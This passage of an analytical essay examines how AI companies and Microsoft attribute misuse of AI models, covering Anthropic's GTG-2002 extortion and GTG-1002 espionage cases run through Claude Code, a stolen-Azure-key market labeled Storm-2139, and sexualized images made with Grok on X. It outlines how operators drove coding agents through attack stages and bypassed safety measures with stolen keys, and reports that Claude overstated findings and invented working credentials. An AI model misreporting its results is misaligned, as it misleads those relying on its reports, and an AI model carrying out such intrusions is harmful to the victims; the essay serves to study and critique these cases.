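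Arrests might supply an end date for a team of five, but a loose community may never have one, and analysts may simply start using another name for it. In November 2026, Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) attributed a run of phone-based fraud, data theft and extortion against healthcare and finance to "Com affiliates". That label better reflects how loosely the intruders are connected. But Group-IB had already suggested that Scattered Spider may just be the current name for what researchers used to call the Com. If so, the industry has returned to the older label for the same community.

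## GTG-1002 and GTG-2002, labels an AI company made from its own records

The security companies that tracked Scattered Spider worked mostly from what intruders left behind on victims' networks. A company that hosts an AI model starts with provider records, meaning account, prompt and usage logs that outsiders cannot see. These can include the intruder's exact instructions, the email address and payment details behind an account, and the time of every request. An AI company may therefore fill in the adversary corner of the Diamond Model first, while most of the evidence about victims is on networks it can't see.

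Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published more of this material than most. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence campaigns that the company sometimes caught at the planning stage, before any social media site could have seen a post. But Anthropic cannot see what happens once the work leaves Claude. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has the same problem. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), investigators describe a Russian-speaking malware developer's requests in detail but concede that they could not verify anything the developer did elsewhere. A ban can also fail to stop the harm. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance, because the finished platform ran on other models installed locally.

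The company has strong evidence of which account did something, but it still has to infer who was using the account. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the key owner's expense, and mixed the campaign's traffic with that of the legitimate owners. In that case, provider records would correctly identify the accounts but point to the keys' owners instead of the hacktivist.

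### GTG-2002, an extortionist with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) introduced the label GTG-2002 for a cybercriminal who stole organizations' data and threatened to publish it. This person used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for most stages of the work. Anthropic counted at least 17 victim organizations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

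The records let investigators follow the agent as it scanned networks, sorted stolen files and drafted ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. They also included a file of standing instructions in which the operator had set out preferred methods and asked for replies in Russian. An analyst working from a victim's network would have to infer such habits from traces. Somebody else could copy the file, but it is much better evidence for linking two intrusions to one operator than the agent's choice of tools.

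Anthropic had to infer the rest, including that there was a single operator. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* relays an interview in which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one individual could now do what used to take a team. But the company banned several accounts over the case and did not explain how it had ruled out two people sharing them. The request for Russian replies is a clue to the operator's language, not nationality, and Anthropic named no country and gave no confidence level. The number of victims is also less certain than it looks, since the full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 organizations, while a shorter summary by Anthropic (2025) says the actor targeted them.

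Outsiders could check almost none of Anthropic's account. The instruction file, attack summaries and ransom notes it printed are simulations, with bracketed descriptions in place of the details, and it shared technical indicators only with "key partners". Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the originals, which would expose victims and might instruct imitators. But readers have only the company's wording to go on, and they don't always keep to it. *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign* (Constantinescu, 2025) describes the lone cybercriminal as "a cybercrime gang".

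### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators had built a custom harness that ran many instances of Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organizations. They confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

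The timing of the requests is the best evidence in the report. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type, so the automation is hard to dispute. Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work is less well supported. The company based it on tempo, volume and patterns of activity, and did not publish the calculation. The estimate also excludes building the harness, which Klein, in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, called the hardest part. People also reviewed the results between stages.

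Unlike ordinary server logs, transcripts can include false claims by the model. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting that it had obtained credentials that didn't work. Its report of a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one occurred, and somebody has to confirm it with the victim or by other means. Anthropic did so for the handful of intrusions in the GTG-1002 case but described no such check for the 17 organizations in the GTG-2002 case. CyberScoop did not distinguish claimed break-ins from confirmed ones when it wrote that GTG-1002 had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations".

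The report calls the operators a Chinese state-sponsored group from its first page, without giving reasons or a level of confidence. Anthropic did state "high confidence" elsewhere, in a passage quoted by The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Klein supplied some reasons in the interview with CyberScoop:

- The infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors.
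- The targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably have wanted.
- The operators mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

He added that he could not disclose everything.

The working hours are circumstantial evidence, as CyberScoop noted. China shares its time zone with several other countries, and anyone posing as a Chinese government employee could keep the same schedule. The choice of targets narrows the list of suspects somewhat, but other governments also spy on technology companies and ministries. The value of the overlaps depends on what they were, which Klein didn't specify. A private server that only one earlier group had used would be strong evidence, whereas an address at a cheap hosting company would be weak. The tools don't help much, because the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source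 security software that thousands of people use. The harness was probably the rarest trait in the case, but Anthropic described it only in outline, so another company would struggle to recognize it.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Later cases weaken this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported users they link to Chinese state bodies or their contractors, and most of these users seem to have chosen American models for ordinary work such as translation, drafting and code. But those attributions also rest on the companies' private records.

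### The missing indicators

Critics mostly objected to what the report left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack said it lacked even an "attribution hint" and rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed.

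Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to share them with the general public. That is a fair answer to the worry that defenders had nothing to work with, at least for the defenders who received the indicators. If Beaumont is right that the tools were ordinary, publishing the indicators might not have protected many others anyway. Klein's reply does not address people who wanted to test the claim about China. A list of addresses would not have settled that question, but other companies could have checked it against their own records of Chinese groups.

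Other organizations have since repeated the attribution. A 2026 study by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks cites Anthropic's high confidence. MITRE ATT&CK uses more cautious wording, listing the case as a campaign by a "likely China nexus" actor. Neither adds independent evidence, so the attribution still rests on Anthropic's judgement.

Anthropic's practice has improved. In its September 2026 report, the company published addresses, domains and other indicators for many cases and gave separate confidence levels for some of its judgements. For example, it had only low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. It also reported that two members of a hacking team, probably based in Changsha, were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province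 and that one had interned at a Chinese security company. Readers can't verify those details from the report, but they can see what kind of evidence the attribution depends on.

### Groups, operations and borrowed names

GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal label for actors it observes abusing AI. The word "group" implies more than the "uncategorized" in Mandiant's UNC labels, though the number makes the label sound just as neutral. The cases in the September 2026 report differ greatly.

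| Label | Whom Anthropic placed under it |
|---|---|
| GTG-50027 | One account holder, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service |
| GTG-54006 | One person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts |
| GTG-24015 | Individual users of four accounts who supplied several Russian state media outlets |
| GTG-34001 | Users of three accounts, each tied to a different Iranian propaganda institution |
| GTG-50014 | Several clusters of suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective |

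Readers can tell whether a label means a person, a team or a category only by reading the text of each case. The ShinyHunters case raises the same difficulty as Scattered Spider. Anthropic acknowledges that the ShinyHunters affiliates seemed disparate and had their own tools and ways of working, yet it concludes from their similar approaches and objectives that they belonged to "the same overall operation". People in a loose community would also pick up similar methods from one another.

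The numbering also changed, from four digits in 2025 to five in 2026. The newer report mentions "GTG-10002, as previously reported", which is presumably GTG-1002, but a search for the old label would miss it.

OpenAI usually names the activity instead of the actor. Its reports describe operations called "Phish and Scripts", "Stop News" and "Nine—emdash Line", and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added "Date Bait" and "Trolling Stone". These joking names are open to the same complaint as Microsoft's Pistachio Tempest. But naming an operation commits the company to less than naming an actor, because an operation can end and its name doesn't suggest that it has members. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) named two clusters of accounts after their themes, "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". Investigators linked the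 second to Chinese interests but could not establish which institution its users worked for. They also found that one of its accounts had posted the same images as accounts from "Nine—emdash Line", but judged this insufficient to connect the two operations. An analyst with a single label for pro-Chinese influence work might easily have merged them.

OpenAI gives some of its clusters only a description. It banned a set of accounts whose Korean-speaking users were developing malware. Their language, working hours and themes fitted what other companies had published about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts because it could not do so independently. It had firmer evidence in the "Phish and Scripts" case, where someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages in a campaign already known to security companies.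 Provider records are most useful when they produce this kind of match, because it ties an account to evidence from the victims' side.

Google tends to reuse existing names for groups. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, Google reported misuse of its Gemini model by the Iranian-linked APT42, the North Korean UNC2970 and the China-linked APT31. Google can reuse these names because it owns Mandiant, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations at victims as well as on Gemini. A defender who reads that APT42 has begun using AI can look up years of earlier reports. But if Google matches a Gemini account to the wrong group, readers will attribute that group's sponsor, motives and past victims to an unknown user. A new label like GTG-1002 avoids that mistake, but defenders have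 no earlier reports to look up under it.

Anthropic sometimes gives an actor its own label and also relates it to a publicly known group. It labeled a Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29.

### One operator, several models

Each AI company sees only its own users, and people who misuse AI often use more than one company's models. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a compromise of Mexican government and water-utility systems in which the intruders used OpenAI's models alongside Claude. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image prompts, but Claude couldn't generate images, so the pictures probably came from another company's model. The users behind "Phish and Scripts" asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could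 not determine whether they did.

Suppose someone uses models from three providers, asking one to research a company's staff, another to write them a polite email and the third to debug a program that collects passwords. The first two requests look like ordinary office work, and the third may look like a programming exercise. Each provider has too little evidence to justify a ban, let alone an attribution. If two of them notice something, they will probably create two labels for one person, and anyone adding up the providers' reports will count two actors. A provider may also underestimate an operator, since someone who seems unskilled on Claude may be doing the difficult parts elsewhere.

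Companies have connected some of these fragments because one chose to publish its findings or alert another. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's detailed public reporting for the connection. A tip from OpenAI about people returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

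Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a permanent "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" to pool signals from AI companies, cloud platforms and other providers. It would help most with indicators that match exactly, such as an email address or a payment card. Prompts are harder to pool because they contain innocent customers' private business, and because two strangers can easily ask for the same thing. Bouwman and colleagues could measure how little two threat-intelligence feeds overlapped because a paying customer had access to both. A similar test for AI companies would require records that each company keeps private.

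### Profiles without names

Anthropic has also tried describing misusers in bulk without identifying them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The investigators summarized each account's activity, extracted the methods described in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK's list of techniques. This produced 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques and all 14 of the list's tactics, the broad stages and aims of an attack. Guru, Moix and Klein call the resulting map the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

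An "actor" in this study is a banned account, so one person with 29 accounts could count as 29 actors, and five people sharing a login would count as one. Yet the study treats GTG-1002 as one actor with a single profile, although Anthropic had banned several accounts over that campaign. The study also includes only accounts with enough detail to map, so its percentages of actors describe well-documented banned accounts, not everyone who misuses AI.

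Every actor gets a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score or ARiES, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the malicious intent is, technical skill (as graded by Claude), threat-intelligence signals and attempts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is, with coding agents and direct software access scoring highest.
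- Impact, up to 30 points, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself. Suppose this user gets 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 25 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 55, which is above the study's average of 46.8. The score can therefore reflect unintended danger, which is hard to fit into the Diamond Model or the STIX definition of a threat actor. However, it measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. It also depends partly on the AI model used, so the same person could score differently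 with a different tool.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They say better detection may explain some of the increase. The most common technique family, developing tools such as malware, appeared in 574 of the 832 accounts. Only 54 accounts used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network (lateral movement), but their average score was 56.4.

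These figures also show that such a profile is of little use for attribution. Under the weighting that Berninger described, tool development would have a weight of ln(832/574), or 0.4, and lateral movement ln(832/54), or 2.7. The custom loader in the invented example had 6.2. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number, and several low-risk actors used more. The way its harness chained the steps together set it apart, and MITRE's list had no entry for that. If technique lists cannot pick out the most dangerous actor in the data, they are unlikely to distinguish two ordinary ones.

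For many purposes, the offenders' names don't matter. A security team deciding what to monitor needs to know that more intruders are using AI inside networks, but not who they are. Anonymous profiles avoid giving offenders publicity, accusing a government or implying that 832 accounts belong to one group. They also protect people the company has misidentified, which is a real risk when stolen keys point to the wrong owner.

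However, the labels don't help a prosecutor or a government considering sanctions, and a victim can't tell whether its intruder is in the data. Outsiders also can't check for duplicates. Anthropic could reduce that problem without naming anyone by publishing how many accounts it believes belong to the same operator and how confident it is in each match.

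## Storm-2139, a label for a market in stolen AI access

When somebody uses a stolen API key, provider records point to the key's owner. Microsoft ran into this problem in late July 2024, when it noticed that customers' keys were being used to make prohibited images on its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's text and image models for businesses. The keys turned out to be stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), people in several countries had built software that used the keys and sold access to others, and together the sellers and buyers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

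Microsoft tracked these people as Storm-2139, one of its provisional labels. They were connected mainly by trade, with some supplying access and others using it, whereas Scattered Spider's teams shared methods. Microsoft publicly named four of the people in Storm-2139 seven months after it noticed the images.

### Builders, suppliers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three roles. Creators built the tools. Providers modified the tools and supplied them to customers, often with several levels of service and payment. Users made the images.

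An investigator can establish a person's role from what they did, such as maintaining code, running a server or requesting a picture. Showing that they belonged to a group takes further evidence, such as a common plan, a leader, or at least some knowledge of the other members. Microsoft published little evidence of that kind. It alleged that the network worked as "a continuing unit", but the most specific tie it described was that at least two of the defendants were known associates. A market can work without closer ties, because a seller who wants money and a buyer who wants pictures can trade without knowing who else is buying.

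People in different roles also caused different harms, so who was "behind" Storm-2139 depends on which harm is meant. Whoever stole and resold the keys harmed the companies that paid for them, while whoever requested a sexual image of a celebrity harmed the person in it. The software's developer may have done neither directly. In the Diamond Model, an analyst investigating one of the images would treat the customer as the adversary, and the software and servers as capability and infrastructure. An analyst investigating the stolen keys would treat the supplier as the adversary.

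The roles overlapped, though. Microsoft's diagram of the network shows "Fiz" as a provider, but according to the complaint, Fiz also controlled the source code of the program that customers used. In court, Microsoft merged the builders and suppliers into a single class, "Infrastructure Provider Defendants". Assigning a role to each act is probably better than assigning one to each person, because in a small market the same person may write the software and sell access.

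### Does one purchase make someone a member?

Microsoft's public statement counts users as one of the three parts of Storm-2139, which would include someone who bought access once, made a dozen harmless landscape images and never spoke to another customer. The complaint is narrower. It describes 13 people and places ten of them in an "Azure Abuse Enterprise". Nine of the 13 appear only as numbered "Does", the usual placeholder for unknown defendants in American courts.

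| People | Alleged role | How far Microsoft publicly identified them | Listed in the "Enterprise"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadegarnia, Yuen, Krysiak, Tấn | Builders and suppliers | By name | Yes |
| Doe 2 | Builder or supplier | As a resident of Illinois, name withheld | Yes, though no longer a defendant |
| Doe 3 | Supplier | By alias and apparent country | Yes |
| Does 4–7 | Users who made abusive images | By alias | Yes |
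| Does 8–10 | Users with no known prohibited images | By apparent country | No |

Does 8 to 10, who apparently live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, resemble the buyer of landscapes. Microsoft accused them of using stolen access but not of racketeering, the claim that required it to describe an enterprise. That seems fair, but the reason is odd. The stated difference between them and Does 4 to 7 is what they made, not how often they used the service or whether they knew anyone else in it. An abusive image is good evidence of what its maker did, but it does little to show that the maker belonged to an organization.

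Microsoft alleged that Does 4 to 7 contributed "resources, devices, and prompt engineering" (prompt engineering is work on the wording of requests). If they passed that work on to other customers, they did more than buy access. But the complaint describes all four in almost the same words apart from the alias, so it doesn't show who contributed what.

Microsoft did not keep to these distinctions elsewhere in the filing. It alleged that every defendant acted as the agent of all the others, which would make a user in Paraguay an agent of a supplier in Vietnam. Such language is common in complaints, but it does not fit a market well. The case title, listed by Law360 as *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), also describes seven end users as operating the network.

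The single buyer belongs to the market, but calling that person a member of Storm-2139 only adds the suggestion of a gang. "Used access supplied by Storm-2139" would be more accurate. Microsoft has labeled sellers and customers separately in other cases. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions, describes Storm-1152 as a Vietnamese operation that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Its customers included Octo Tempest, Microsoft's name for Scattered Spider. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) labels a marketplace for phishing tools Storm-3119 and the operators of the phishing kits Storm-2990.

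Lawsuits give plaintiffs reasons to define a group broadly. In June 2026 Microsoft used racketeering law to treat two malware families, Amadey and StealC, as one conspiracy. Separate criminals had developed them, but Microsoft said they relied on the same infrastructure and operated in concert. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes another Microsoft racketeering suit, in which two unnamed defendants allegedly sold fraudulent software certificates to the other two. Suing the participants together lets Microsoft act against a whole supply chain, and in the Storm-2139 case it also asked for triple damages. These are sensible reasons to sue people together, but they are not evidence that those people formed one group.

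### From ten John Does to four names

Microsoft first sued on December 19, 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reported that the company accused ten people of computer fraud, copyright and trademark violations, and racketeering. Microsoft did not know their names, so it described them by the websites and tools they used. The court authorized Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Steven Masada announced the case on behalf of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* when the court unsealed the complaint in January 2025.

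People in the network's online channels began guessing who the John Does were. Some posted the names, personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. On January 11 an anonymous user of the forum 4chan discussed Fiz's real name. Jessica Lyons of The Register reported that Microsoft's filings cited this post as disclosing at least part of the name.

Others wrote to the lawyers directly. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes an email whose sender told them to look for "a guy named drago", who was supposedly using and selling Azure access. A second informant pointed to a chat server that offered access for more than $100. "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything," this person wrote, calling the sellers "the real enterprise unlike the other group". Microsoft presented these messages as examples of what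 its lawyers received after the suit, and said several came from suspected members of Storm-2139 who were trying to blame other members.

The second informant described two groups, only one of which sold access. Microsoft put both under one label. The informant may have been lying to protect friends or hurt a competitor. But the people who denounced each other within days of the lawsuit may also have been rivals who never thought of themselves as colleagues. The emails fit that explanation as well as they fit a gang breaking up.

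On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") of Iran, Alan Krysiak ("Drago") of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") of Vietnam. The amended complaint identifies Yadegarnia as the former Doe 1 but gives no earlier Doe number for the other three, which suggests Microsoft added them after the case began. The informants had mentioned "drago" and "asakuri", but Microsoft didn't say how much the informants' messages contributed to the identifications.

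The published evidence links activity to aliases much better than it links aliases to people. Microsoft tied each of the four to particular tools, code or stolen credentials. An account that maintains a program's source code is clearly connected to that program, and such traces are far stronger evidence than a similar style of attack. To connect accounts to real people, the complaint mostly just cites "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence). Microsoft's public statement adds a screenshot of a LinkedIn profile and forum chatter about Fiz's name. The chatter would be weak evidence by itself, since people were exposing and accusing each other in the same channels. Microsoft may well have had better evidence that it did not publish.

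Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, Doe 2, but reserved the right to refile them. Public naming is therefore a poor measure of how much an investigator knows, since an unnamed person may be unidentified or may have had their name withheld to protect a possible criminal case.

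### How far a court tested the label

Storm-2139 worked better than most actor labels because Microsoft used it to organize evidence during the investigation, then published it alongside four names and specific allegations. Yadegarnia could try to refute the allegation that he controlled a certain website on certain dates, whereas nobody can refute the claim that "Storm-2139 did it", because anyone who turns out to be innocent falls outside the label.

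The lawsuit also forced Microsoft to say who did what, whereas a threat report could have blamed all of Storm-2139 for everything and few readers would have objected. The seven claims cover different sets of people. Only two, trafficking in the tools and racketeering, name Yuen, because Microsoft did not accuse him of breaking into its service himself. Four name Does 8 to 10.

But the court has tested Microsoft's claims only in a limited way so far. Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) notes that Microsoft filed the original complaint under seal, so the defendants could hardly have contested the seizure before it happened. The seizure order shows that a judge found Microsoft's case strong enough to take a website offline, but it doesn't establish that the defendants formed an enterprise. Cases against distant or unknown defendants often end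 without anyone arguing for the defense. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, DeArcy Hall (2021) granted Microsoft much of what it wanted against two unnamed botnet operators by default judgment, which a court can grant when defendants don't respond. Microsoft also sought a default judgment against three named people in the Storm-1152 case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*.

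Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. Its list of legal actions, which includes cases up to June 2026, shows no arrest, conviction or final judgment for Storm-2139. It does include arrests in Nigeria over a phishing service called RaccoonO365 and prison sentences in Egypt over another, Fake ONNX, so Microsoft does publicize such results when it has them. The four people have therefore been publicly accused for well over a year with no reported verdict. Naming the wrong person can ruin their life, a far greater harm than assigning the wrong Storm number, which is a good reason to keep using the number until the evidence about a person is strong.

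The label also lasted longer than it might have. Microsoft now calls the operation "FizzDogg, also tracked as Storm-2139" and describes it as a group. The name FizzDogg seems to come from one defendant's alias. Malpedia's *Storm-2139*, an entry in a reference catalogue of malware and threat actors, calls it "a cybercrime group" and describes the four defendants as "associated" with it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 955* lists Storm-2139, the Azure Abuse Enterprise and the individual suspects as if they were all separate parties, so anyone counting the entries would count the same people more than once.

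Microsoft, which was a victim and held the provider records, made nearly all of these choices itself. It chose the label and, as plaintiff, decided whom to sue. It also drew the boundary around abuse of its own service, although it alleged that Krysiak and Tấn had tools for several other companies' models and that Yuen had adapted one for Google's cloud. If Google had started from its own stolen keys, it might have found some of the same suppliers with different customers and given them a different name. The court could decide whether Microsoft had proved its claims against the defendants, but it had no reason to consider whether another boundary would have described the market better.

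Most of the customers have not been identified. All four people Microsoft named were on the supply side, and none of the seven users it sued has been publicly named. The people who requested the sexual images, and so did the most direct harm to the celebrities in them, are known by alias at most. An anonymous informant claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users. That figure may be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, Microsoft sued about one user for every 500 on that service alone.

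Suppliers may well have been the right priority, because one supplier can serve thousands of customers, but the trade did not depend on these particular suppliers. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets that were selling stolen access to AI models in November 2026. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) summarizes Google's findings that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that one service Google believes runs on stolen keys was selling unlimited use for about $60 a month.

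## Sexualized images made with Grok, many users and no group

At the end of 2025, anyone with an account on the social network X could get sexualized pictures of real people for free by replying to a post, whereas Storm-2139's customers had to find a seller before they could make prohibited images. Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok, a chatbot with its own X account. Users tagged that account under photos of women and children and asked it to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly.

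The making of sexualized images with Grok was diffuse misuse, meaning harm done by many people who share a tool, a forum or a trend but have no common leadership or plan. Everyone could see which tool people used and what they asked it for, but this did not show that a group was behind the requests.

### Two weeks on X

X introduced a feature for altering real photos on December 29, according to Newswav. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini two days later, and interest surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Because the feature and Musk's post came so close together, these totals can't show which contributed more to the increase.

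Four teams or researchers estimated how many of the images were sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) analyzed a sample for the research group AI Forensics. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues made their own estimate and described another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit.

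| Who | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, with no filter for content | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | Images posted in 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
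| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random images from December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

These results are closer than they look when expressed as daily rates, at about 160,000 images a day for Oh, 200,000 for Conger and colleagues, and 270,000 for the Center. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and meant their figure to be conservative. The Center also counted images of men and children and treated swimwear as sexual, a definition that would have included Musk's picture of himself.

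The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few examples, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Yet Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images and calls them child sexual abuse material, a narrower category than the one the Center counted. The larger figure also changed in retelling. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual, but SpaceDaily notes that the Center did not say how many people had consented.

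X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. In a new sample from January 13 and 14, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok's separate website and app still produced far more explicit images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such material was still on the platform.

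Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026, and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page last updated in October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content, and it includes no provisional findings. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle also cites claims in an American lawsuit that xAI lacked industry-standard safeguards, and French prosecutors' suspicion that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's market value. All of these proceedings concern the company or its owner rather than the users who requested the images.

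### Why the requests cluster so easily

Two bikini requests match at two corners of the Diamond Model because both use Grok as the capability and X as the infrastructure. Their wording is also often nearly the same. An analyst who followed the rule that two shared traits make a link would put hundreds of thousands of strangers into one cluster.

Berninger's weights prevent this if the analyst compares each request with others from the same week. Every image in Bouchaud's sample came from Grok, so the use of Grok has a weight of ln(1), or 0. Minimal attire appeared in 53% of the images, so its weight is ln(1/0.53), or 0.6, compared with 6.2 for the custom loader in the invented example. So two people who both asked Grok for a bikini picture have left almost no evidence that they know each other.

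The weights can fail early in a wave, though. If an analyst adds the first two bikini requests to an archive of 1,000 older incidents, none of which involved Grok, each trait the requests share will look as rare as the custom loader, and the two requests will look like the work of one person. But every request on X publicly showed other users how to make similar ones, so a trait could go from rare to common within days.

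Unit 42 usually observes a cluster for six months before naming it as a group, so it would also not have named this one, because the wave on X lasted about two weeks. The cluster would have failed TrendAI's test of rival explanations too, since users almost certainly copied one another. The cluster is real even though it has no operator, and it is still useful to describe and measure the trend.

### What investigators can attribute

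Single requests are the easiest to attribute. Each is a public post with an account name and a time, and Grok's answer appears below it. X also holds provider records, which should include payment details for paying users, but an investigator would still have to show who was using the account.

Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 images each, though some of those users asked for harmless pictures. The true average is probably higher, because a sample misses most of what a prolific user makes. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot on X, found that most users who prompt it do so only once. That study covers all uses, mainly questions about facts, so it is only indirect evidence about the undressing requests. Together the two findings suggest that many people made these requests, but they don't rule out a smaller core who did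 so repeatedly.

Investigators may also find smaller groups among these users. TechSpot reports that Ashley St Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said his supporters were using Grok to make a form of revenge porn of her. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, describes a woman who became a target after she criticized the trend. These cases suggest retaliation, a motive most users did not need to make such images. Millions of people admire Musk, so shared admiration for him would not show that the attacks were coordinated. Stronger evidence would include a post calling for them or the same accounts repeatedly targeting the same woman.

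The capability is also easy to attribute, because xAI built the image tool and X let users call on it under anyone's photo. The number of sexualized images fell after X changed its rules, which is good evidence that the company's choices affected the amount of harm, although some users may have lost interest or moved to the app.

### The fake images of Taylor Swift

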